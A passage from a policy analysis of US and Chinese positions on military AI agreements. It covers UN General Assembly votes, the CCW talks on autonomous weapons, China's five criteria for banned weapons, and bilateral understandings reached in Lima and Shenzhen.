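On those assumptions, the refusals of 2024 and 2026 should count for far more than the earlier endorsements, which weakens the critics' case against the claim. But the assumptions hold only if governments refuse mainly because of their armed forces. If many instead refuse because of quarrels between allies, dislike of the sponsor or a change of administration, the figures might be 50 per cent of resistant governments and 40 per cent of the others. A refusal would then raise the chance of resistance only to about 56 per cent. People who spoke to Reuters in A Coruña said such quarrels mattered at the summit, which makes the second set of figures more plausible than the first for the United States in 2026. Choosing between them is harder for China, because it has refused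 three times and has never said why.

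## United Nations votes and the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments often explain their votes at the UN, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing explained why it declined to endorse the text at A Coruña. Governments have also come closest to negotiating a binding rule on military AI at the UN. General Assembly resolutions pass by majority but are not binding. CCW members can add binding protocols to an existing treaty, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol.

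### Votes on three subjects

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, its first on military AI in general in 2024, and its first on AI in nuclear command and control in 2025. Drafts on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, where every member state has a vote, and then to the full Assembly. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

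| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain (2025) | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command and control (2025) | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons (2026) | 163–5–9 | – | Against |

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* gives the 2025 totals. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) gives the total for the vote on 29 October 2026. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the other four votes against the 2026 text, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations".

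The American opposition is recent. In 2024 the Biden administration voted for the resolution on military AI and for that year's text on autonomous weapons. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the military AI resolution both covered armed forces, so the lack of a carve-out cannot by itself explain why the American vote changed. The resolution's Dutch sponsors said the main new element in 2025 was a proposal for three days of informal talks in Geneva, which UN officials expected to cost about $78,000.

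The American delegate explained the vote on 6 November 2025, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said the resolution risked "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American "war fighters", and that letting the UN determine AI's future would violate national sovereignty. The United States would welcome talks on the subject outside the UN. It also rejected the idea that human rights law was relevant to military AI and cast the only vote against the paragraph on that point.

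The mention of "war fighters" supports the idea that Washington wants to keep its armed forces free of restrictions. But three months later, when the administration voted against a scientific panel with no military remit, it also cited sovereignty and UN overreach, objections that a military carve-out would not have addressed. Dislike of the UN cannot be the whole explanation either, because the United States also did not endorse the text of the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN.

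The United States also opposed many other disarmament texts in 2025, so its votes against the AI resolutions are weak evidence of its position on AI in particular. It was the only country to vote against resolutions on the nuclear test ban treaty and on environmental norms in arms control.

The United States opposed several paragraphs of the military AI resolution, but China did not join it. According to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), China voted for the paragraph on human rights law and for another on the "responsible" use of military AI, on which the United States abstained. The second vote is hard to reconcile with the complaint by Beijing Daily journalist Jin Liang that the phrase "responsible use" was too vague at A Coruña. China had accepted similar wording at the UN three months before A Coruña, which fits the view that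 it cares who sponsors a text and where.

Reaching Critical Will lists China among the governments that explained their votes on autonomous weapons and on nuclear command, but not among those that explained their votes on military AI in general. Delegations often use these explanations to record reservations, so China may have had more doubts about the two narrower texts. On 29 October 2026, five countries voted against negotiations on autonomous weapons. China was not one of them, but it could have either voted in favor or abstained.

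The nuclear resolution had the least support of the three. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, both the United States and Russia opposed it. A year earlier, under Biden, the United States had endorsed human control over nuclear use at the Seoul summit. But the change of president probably doesn't fully explain the US opposition, because France and Britain joined the United States in explaining their position on the UN text.

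The exchange went ahead in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first gathering on military AI under UN auspices.

### How the CCW talks work

The CCW, which dates from 1980, is a framework convention. Its main treaty contains general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in protocols that states join separately. The latest of the five protocols, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

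A Group of Governmental Experts has held talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. Any member state can take part, so the experts are in practice national delegations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, noted in August 2026 that the group's most recent mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of that year. The word "instrument" was deliberately open and could mean a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines.

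The group worked from a rolling text, a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on. It had two tiers, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty praised this structure and the draft's emphasis on the role of humans. The definition of the first tier is very important because a weapon that falls inside it is banned, while a weapon just outside it may need only some extra testing or supervision.

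The Dutch foreign minister announced on 5 September 2026 that 128 countries had reached consensus in the group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had already accused leading countries of stalling. Under a consensus rule, the final wording has to be acceptable to the most reluctant government, so the agreement is weak evidence of how much most of the 128 countries wanted.

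### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference that would decide what to do with the experts' work opened in Geneva on 16 November. Beforehand, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 more in 2028, leading to a draft protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish the negotiations in a single year.

The proposal lost most of its force over the week. The table follows *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty.

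| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft ready by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
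| Saturday 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The changes reduced what states were committing to, though the subject was still autonomous weapons. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" meant states no longer committed to a binding result, and replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" meant they no longer committed to bargaining over one. Without the words "prohibitions and restrictions", the mandate no longer required the result to forbid anything.

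The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports both reactions. It also cites Stop Killer Robots' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

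Løvold attributes the final objections to Russia, whose delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. He says the United States had earlier helped weaken the text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blames opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

None of these accounts names China as an obstacle, which is some evidence that China was more willing than Russia to see talks proceed. The evidence is weak because once Russia had blocked a proposal, China had no reason to voice any doubts it had about a treaty.

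The result counts against one version of the claim that the United States and China join AI agreements only when military uses are excluded. Both are parties to the CCW, and either could have blocked the new mandate. Instead, both agreed that diplomats should spend two years drafting an instrument about weapons, and neither walked out. Neither demanded that the experts consider only civilian AI, but that demand would have made no sense in a convention on weapons. Both also keep a veto over the process, and taking part in such talks commits a government to very little.

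### The American position: existing law and voluntary rules

American opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons predates the Trump administration. In December 2021, under Biden, an American delegate in Geneva rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. The United States argued that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. That law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. On this view, states should spell out how to apply those duties to autonomous weapons, and a new treaty would add little or forbid useful technology too early.

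The United States was willing to discuss the content of rules. In 2023 it and several allies proposed draft articles at the CCW that would have prohibited, for example, autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. Humanitarian law already forbids such weapons, so the prohibition would not have taken away any that the American armed forces were allowed to have. The other measures the United States favoured were similar to the reviews and testing that Directive 3000.09 already required.

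JURIST reports that the American delegation again preferred voluntary norms in November 2026, so the basic position is the same under Trump as it was under Biden. The attitude to the UN's role has changed, however. Biden's diplomats opposed a treaty but voted for resolutions that kept the discussion going. Trump's diplomats have also voted against the resolutions, citing sovereignty as much as the adequacy of existing law.

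Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing law was written for human decisions. A commander who judges whether an attack is proportionate weighs the military value of a target against the civilians nearby at that moment. If a weapon chooses its target an hour after launch, the street the commander assessed may have since filled with people. The law still applies, but it does not settle how long the weapon may search, how large an area it may cover or how closely someone must watch it. Voluntary guidelines could set the same limits as a treaty, but a government could drop them whenever they became inconvenient.

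For the United States, then, the important variable is legal force. It has been able to discuss fairly detailed rules on autonomous weapons as long as they did not bind it. This is compatible with M in the earlier model being strongly negative for a binding treaty and near zero or slightly positive for guidelines. American participation in the CCW is therefore weak evidence of what Washington would accept from an agency whose rules were legally binding.

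### China's five criteria

China announced in April 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not have covered developing or producing them, so an army could have built and stockpiled them without breaking it.

China still supports a treaty in principle. In an October 2025 statement, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW the most appropriate forum and backed a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The ministry set no date or test for meeting that condition, so China can support a treaty while postponing it. This allows China to look more forthcoming than the United States without accepting anything yet.

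China's 2022 working paper for the CCW shows more clearly what such a treaty would forbid. It divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they may use under human control. It lists five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, largely repeated from a paper China submitted in 2018.

1. It is lethal, meaning that it carries a payload capable of killing.
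2. It is autonomous in a strong sense, with no human intervention or control during the entire process of carrying out its task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
5. It evolves, which means that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Each criterion after the first excludes many real weapons. The second excludes a system that someone supervises for part of its mission, even if it runs by itself for hours. The third excludes any weapon with a working abort command. The fourth excludes weapons that look for particular targets, such as tanks or radars, which is what most armies want a weapon to do. The fifth excludes any system whose software stays fixed after launch.

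A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator might launch one towards a stretch of front line and set it to look for armoured vehicles. It could then attack a vehicle without further approval, but the operator could call it back until the final dive.

| Criterion | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, it carries a warhead |
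| No human control throughout | No, the operator sets the mission and can intervene |
| Impossible to terminate | No, the operator can recall it |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it searches for armoured vehicles |
| Evolution | No, its software does not change in flight |

The munition fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon but meets only one of the five criteria. Many of the weapons that worry campaigners are of this kind, and China's ban would not cover them.

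The ban might not apply even if the recall function failed. If an enemy jammed the radio link ten minutes after launch, nobody could supervise or stop the munition, so it would arguably meet the second and third criteria for the rest of the flight. But it would still be searching for armoured vehicles and its software would still be fixed, so the ban would cover it only if meeting three criteria were enough.

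The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. It presents them as basic features of unacceptable weapons and describes the list as open to additions, which suggests that all five are required. Any one alone cannot be enough, because the first would then ban every lethal autonomous weapon and leave almost nothing in the "acceptable" category. China could resolve this by saying how many of the characteristics a weapon must have.

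If a weapon must meet every criterion on the list, very few weapons would qualify. Even if each criterion applied independently to half of all autonomous weapons, only one in 32 would meet all five. The real proportion is probably much lower. A machine that nobody can stop, that kills whatever it finds and that develops abilities its makers did not foresee would be as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so a commander could not lawfully use such a weapon.

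Under China's proposal, a weapon must do more to count as acceptable than to avoid the ban. It must remain under human control, people must be able to suspend it at any time, and its use must respect the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The munition would probably qualify while its radio link worked. After the jamming it would be neither acceptable, since nobody could suspend it, nor unacceptable, since it would lack at least two of the five characteristics. The proposal's effect on armies depends mainly on how a treaty would treat weapons that fall into neither category. States would have to give up some of the weapons they want most if every autonomous weapon had to stay within the acceptable category, but almost nothing if the treaty banned only the unacceptable ones.

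### Whether a narrow definition is a carve-out

In these talks, both governments seek terms that their own programmes would already satisfy, and neither asks to keep military AI off the agenda. The United States seeks such terms mainly by opposing legally binding rules, and China by defining the prohibited weapons narrowly and waiting for the right conditions before accepting a ban. Either approach can leave a military as unrestricted as an exemption would.

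One can reasonably argue that China's definition amounts to a carve-out, because its five criteria would keep nearly all autonomous weapons outside the ban. Like the vague wording of China's other papers, the criteria would let an agency's charter mention weapons without changing any of them. In the model, an exemption removes the military part of the deal, so M no longer matters. A sufficiently narrow definition keeps the military part but reduces the loss from it almost to zero. In either case, a state with a positive C joins.

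One argument against the word "carve-out" is that every arms treaty has to define what it covers. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not rangefinders or other military lasers that might blind someone by accident. The United States and China both joined it. Few people would say that the protocol exempts the military, because it binds only armed forces. The definition was narrow, but it covered weapons that someone wanted, since a Chinese manufacturer was offering a blinding laser for sale that year.

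A definition also allows more scrutiny and revision than an exemption does. If an agreement excludes armed forces, a government can refuse on that ground to answer any question about a weapon. With a definition, other states can ask whether a particular weapon has a recall function, and an inspector, if there were one, could ask to see it work. States can also widen a definition as the technology changes, whereas adding a military remit to a civilian agency would probably mean reopening its charter.

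Counting every permitted weapon as carved out would also make it impossible to disprove the claim that the United States and China insist on carve-outs. Any rule permits whatever it does not forbid, so every arms agreement that either country has ever signed would contain a carve-out.

One practical test of military provisions is whether they would make any member change a weapon, a plan or a procedure. The blinding laser protocol passes this test. China's proposed ban probably fails it on the cumulative reading, and would then have nearly the same effect on armed forces as an exemption. A treaty that also enforced China's conditions for acceptable weapons would pass easily, since an army would have to be able to suspend any autonomous weapon it used. China's position paper therefore contains both a near carve-out and a fairly strict rule, and China has not said which it would insist on in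 a negotiation.

Countries that want a stricter treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions a decade later, after the CCW had failed to ban either. The United States and China had both kinds of weapons in their arsenals and have joined neither treaty. Like the laser protocol, the two treaties contain no exemption for armed forces, but both governments accepted the laser ban, which required them to give up much less. This is what one would expect if they weigh the particular weapons they would lose, and it gives drafters a reason to bargain over definitions before they offer to exempt the military altogether.

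## What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other about military AI

In talks between only the United States and China, no third country can block the result, as Russia did at the UN's CCW conference, so neither government can rely on another country to refuse. Each also knows that the other is being asked to accept the same limits. The two governments have held such talks on AI since 2024, and some of what they have agreed concerns weapons.

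| Exchange | Form | Military AI | Verification | Practice it would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks (May 2024) | Separate readouts | No agreed commitment | None | None |
| Lima meeting (November 2024) | Same point in both readouts | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None publicly known |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Nearly identical written texts | Silence | None | Warnings about AI incidents, once the two sides define them |
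| Crisis-communications memorandum (promised September 2026) | Written text, still to be concluded | Not specific to AI | Not yet known | How the two militaries contact each other in a crisis |
| Shenzhen meeting (November 2026) | Oral, as described by an American official | Human involvement in major military operations | None | Depends on the wording |

### From Geneva to Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to start AI talks between officials when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were set to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge.

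Those officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over the policies that protect American technology. Afterwards, the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement, so the meeting produced no agreement that either could join or refuse. They announced no second round before Biden left office.

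According to the White House, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. The United States had promoted the nuclear principle for years, and China had used the phrase "prudent and responsible" for military AI in its 2023 initiative. Each government seems to have accepted some of the other's language.

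China had not endorsed the Seoul Blueprint two months earlier. The Blueprint's nuclear passage also covered systems that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, such as those that warn of incoming missiles. The Lima statement permits these as long as a human leader decides how to respond, even if the leader has no time to check the warning. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military say that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, which would make fast and accurate warning systems valuable. The Lima statement may therefore have left out the part of the Seoul passage that would have affected a real Chinese programme. But China gave no reason for its decision in Seoul, and it may instead have preferred to deal with Washington directly.

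Neither government is known to have planned to let software decide on a nuclear strike, so each probably gave up little in the Lima statement. It was still a small concession. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match the commitment to human control that the United States, Britain and France had already made. If Beijing had been giving up nothing, it could have made the commitment that month and received credit for it. Instead it waited until November and made the commitment jointly with the American president.

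It is unclear how much the Lima statement still constrains Washington. Trump has since rescinded the domestic framework that contained the American nuclear rule, and his diplomats voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. There is no public sign that either government has withdrawn the statement.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* reports that Xi had proposed the phrase. The summit set a general framework for relations, and the specific agreements on AI came four months later.

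Officials prepared those agreements in September, during AI talks held alongside trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the results.

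Both governments announced a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is a list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American passage on AI, which is nearly the same as the Chinese one. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China expected it "in November 2026".

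The two texts do differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's text never uses that term and calls the same body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference has no practical effect, but it is a reason for caution about Shenzhen. The only account of an agreement on military AI there is American, and Washington had already announced one agreement with Xi that China's text did not reflect.

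Neither passage on AI mentions military uses. *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (Guangming Online, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". This broad wording could cover military misuse or only criminal misuse.

The channel's value depends on which incidents it covers, and Berkowitz notes that this is unclear, as is what each side would tell the other. Suppose the Chinese armed forces lost control of an AI system built to break into foreign networks, and it began spreading through American hospitals. A warning would help the United States contain the damage, but it would reveal a secret Chinese programme. The Chinese military would have to give that warning, and expose the programme, if the channel covered any dangerous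 loss of control, but not if it covered only civilian accidents.

The United States and the Soviet Union settled a similar question in a 1971 agreement, in which each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. The public texts of September 2026 neither name events to be reported nor create a duty to report them.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as also hoping to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". It also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails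 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Public reporting up to early December does not describe a separate session. Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and Yonhap took the phrase "next exchange" to refer to that meeting, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the round. The Treasury has been the dialogue's most visible American sponsor, which suggests that the dialogue was not mainly about military AI.

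### The military memorandum

In a separate paragraph on military matters, the Chinese list of September outcomes includes a promise by the two armed forces to finish a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and staying in contact during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also attributes this item to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.

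Military contacts between the two countries have been fragile. China cut off several of them in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It agreed at Woodside to restore them. A memorandum might make it harder to break contact when the two sides most need it, although it could not force either side to answer a call.

A working group from the two militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The Chinese spokesperson's account of the meeting did not mention AI. By mid-November, the two sides had not finished the memorandum on preventing military incidents. Disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для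 предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), the Russian magazine Profile's summary of a South China Morning Post report. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the reluctance over the memorandum was at least partly American.

This arrangement appears to put AI in one set of talks and the armed forces in another, though the published texts don't prevent the AI dialogue from discussing weapons. Supporters of military carve-outs could cite it as the two governments' natural preference, but the separation would be hard to maintain. If an American drone boat collided with a Chinese patrol ship because the boat's navigation software had misread the ship's course, the accident would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and officials could report it through either channel.

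### What each side said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI, and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

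China's account is different. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention military uses. Xinhua presents this as a call by Xi, but reports that the two sides agreed on other points, such as a plan to put the new relationship into practice.

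The Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), has the same sentence about human control. It names four Chinese officials at the meeting: Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; Wang Yi; He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade with Washington; and Huang Kunming, who heads the Communist Party in Guangdong province. None of the four is a defence official, but others whom it does not name also attended.

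No known Chinese statement up to early December confirms or denies Bessent's account, though the Foreign Ministry could easily have corrected a false report about its president. Xi's remark is also compatible with the account, since China has long said that weapons should stay under human control. The leaders most likely discussed the principle and agreed on it in general terms. The Shenzhen understanding still takes a weaker form than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

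Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. According to AsiaOne, the agreement also requires "other safeguards", but the outlet does not quote Bessent naming any.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding partly renews the Lima statement under a new American president, since a nuclear strike would be a major military action by any definition. The standard may be lower, though, because the leaders in Lima spoke of human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in one. An officer who has thirty seconds to object to a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but probably not in control of it.

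### Would the understanding restrict a drone swarm?

Suppose a commander launches 200 armed drones towards an area where enemy vehicles are gathering. The drones search for an hour, share sensor data and choose their own targets. This swarm is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the interview, and they give different answers.

| Bessent's description | Does the swarm comply? |
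|---|---|
| Humans are involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes | Only if approving the launch counts as being involved in each later choice of target |
| SI is not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably not, if the attack is large enough to be "major" |
| No major operation begins "without a human being involved" | Yes, because the commander launched it |

The last description would restrict almost nothing about the swarm. A person launches nearly every autonomous weapon, so a rule about the start of an operation would not limit what the weapon does by itself after launch. The rule would forbid a system that started an offensive by itself, which neither government has said publicly that it wants. It might also forbid software that answered a cyberattack with a large counterattack before anyone had approved it. Such software is easier to imagine, because network defenders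 often have only seconds to respond.

Under a strict version of the first description, a person would have to approve each of the 200 targets. At 30 seconds per target, a single operator would need 100 minutes, longer than the drones can fly. Ten operators could finish in ten minutes, but every drone would need a working radio link, which an enemy would try to jam. The army would lose much of the speed and resilience it bought the swarm for.

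The word "major" leaves another gap. A commander could send out 20 swarms of ten drones on separate days, and perhaps no single attack would count as major. Bessent's first description covers "any" military decision, but he used "major" in the other two.

American policy would allow the swarm if senior officials had approved it and its commander exercised "appropriate" judgment. China's 2022 proposal would not ban it either, as long as someone could call the drones back. The Shenzhen understanding therefore lets the commander launch if it is read consistently with both governments' existing positions. The stricter readings would require each government to change its policy, and they are unlikely to have done so in a conversation that China's readout covers in one sentence.

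Unofficial talks have dealt with this kind of problem in more detail. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought together former officials, retired officers and scholars to discuss AI and national security. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms to reduce the risk that the two sides use the same word for different things. The participants do not speak for their governments, so their work is not evidence of what either would sign, but it could save negotiators time if the governments wanted to define "involved" or "major".

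### What the bilateral record is worth

These exchanges give good grounds for doubting that the United States and China need military carve-outs to join AI agreements. In Lima, their leaders took up the subject that such carve-outs exclude and made a joint commitment about nuclear weapons, and neither asked for a national-security exception. China agreed to this soon after refusing a broader text in Seoul, which suggests that it objects to particular wording or forums more than to the subject. A bilateral text also gives each government a commitment made directly to it by the rival it worries about most, which a summit declaration cannot do.

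American behaviour in Shenzhen fits this view too. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI. His treasury secretary then presented a military understanding with China as an achievement. An administration that mainly wanted to keep its armed forces out of AI agreements would have had more reason to accept global rules for civilian AI and refuse to discuss weapons.

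If Xi did agree to what Bessent described, he evidently did not demand access to technology in return for so small a commitment to limits. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on the Monday before the meeting. The US made no public concession on chips that week.

A sceptic would say that each of these commitments restates what both governments already said they were doing. The United States already had its own nuclear rule when Biden went to Lima, and both countries' policies already called for human judgment or control over weapons. Nobody can check compliance either, since a satellite cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target. In the earlier model, M (the value of the military part of a deal) is close to zero for such a promise, so a government could make it happily even if M were strongly negative for any agreement that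 required it to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

The sceptics are right that the terms demand little, which limits what anyone can infer about an agency with real powers. But the claim that participation hinges on carve-outs is about whether an agreement covers the military at all. Lima is fairly good evidence against that claim, because both governments put the same principle in writing. The September texts offer little evidence either way. Shenzhen would be stronger evidence because it reaches beyond nuclear weapons, but only if China confirmed it.

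China may have an opportunity in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they still have tariffs and the trade truce to settle there, and neither government has publicly announced an item on military AI. The militaries could also sign their memorandum then. If both governments' readouts included a sentence on military AI, that would raise the Shenzhen understanding to the level of the Lima statement. A definition of "major military operation" would take it further than anything the two countries have yet agreed.

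## Other explanations for what the two governments signed and refused

The talks between Washington and Beijing complete the list of cases for the four-cell test. The table below grades the specificity of each text, starting with those that cover military AI. A text has low specificity if almost any conduct would satisfy it, medium if it adds a few definite rules or practices to general principles, and high if it consists mainly of definite practices or creates an institution. The grades are rough, and another reader might grade some texts one level higher or lower.

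| Text | Military AI | Legal force | Specificity | Sponsor | Forum | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action (2023) | Covered | None | Low | Netherlands, South Korea | REAIM | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration (2023) | Covered | None | High | United States | US-led group | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Covered | None | Medium | South Korea and co-hosts | REAIM | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
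| Lima statement (2024) | Covered (nuclear only) | None | Medium | Both | Bilateral | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI resolutions (2024, 2025) | Covered | None | Low | Netherlands, South Korea | UN | For, then against | For two disputed paragraphs (2025) |
| Autonomous weapons resolutions (2024–2026) | Covered | None | Low | Austria and others (2025) | UN | For, then against twice | Did not oppose (2026) |
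| Resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Covered | None | Medium | Non-nuclear states | UN | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action (2026) | Covered | None | High | Spain | REAIM | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| CCW mandate (2026) | Covered | Left open | Low | CCW members | CCW | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | Covered | None | Low | Both | Bilateral | Announced | Not confirmed |
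| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Silence | None | Low | Britain | AI summits | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/265 (2024) | Excluded | None | Low | United States | UN | Sponsored | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Silence | None | Low | South Korea | AI summits | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution 78/311 (2024) | Excluded | None | Low | China | UN | Supported | Sponsored |
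| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Excluded | Binding once in force | High | Council of Europe | Council of Europe | Signed | Took no part |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Separate track | None | Medium | UN members | UN | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Silence | None | Low | France | AI summits | Refused | Endorsed |
| UN Scientific Panel and Dialogue (2025, 2026) | Excluded | None | High | Spain, Costa Rica | UN | Joined consensus, then opposed the appointments | Joined consensus, then backed the appointments |
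| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Silence | None | Low | India | AI summits | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | Excluded | Binding once in force | High | China | China-led body | Did not sign | Ratified |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Silence | None | Medium | Both | Bilateral | Agreed | Agreed |

China's abstention on the nuclear command resolution is an inference from two sources. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight countries that voted against the draft in committee, and China is not one of them. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

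Counting each vote, signature or endorsement as one decision gives the following totals.

| | Military AI covered | Military AI left out |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before 20 January 2025 | Joined 6 of 6 | Joined 6 of 6 |
| United States, since then | Joined 2 of 7 | Joined 3 of 6 |
| China, whole period | Joined 3 of 6 | Joined 10 of 11 |

The American total includes Shenzhen, based on Bessent's account. The Chinese totals omit Shenzhen, the abstention, the Council of Europe convention, and the UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, on which China's overall position is uncertain.

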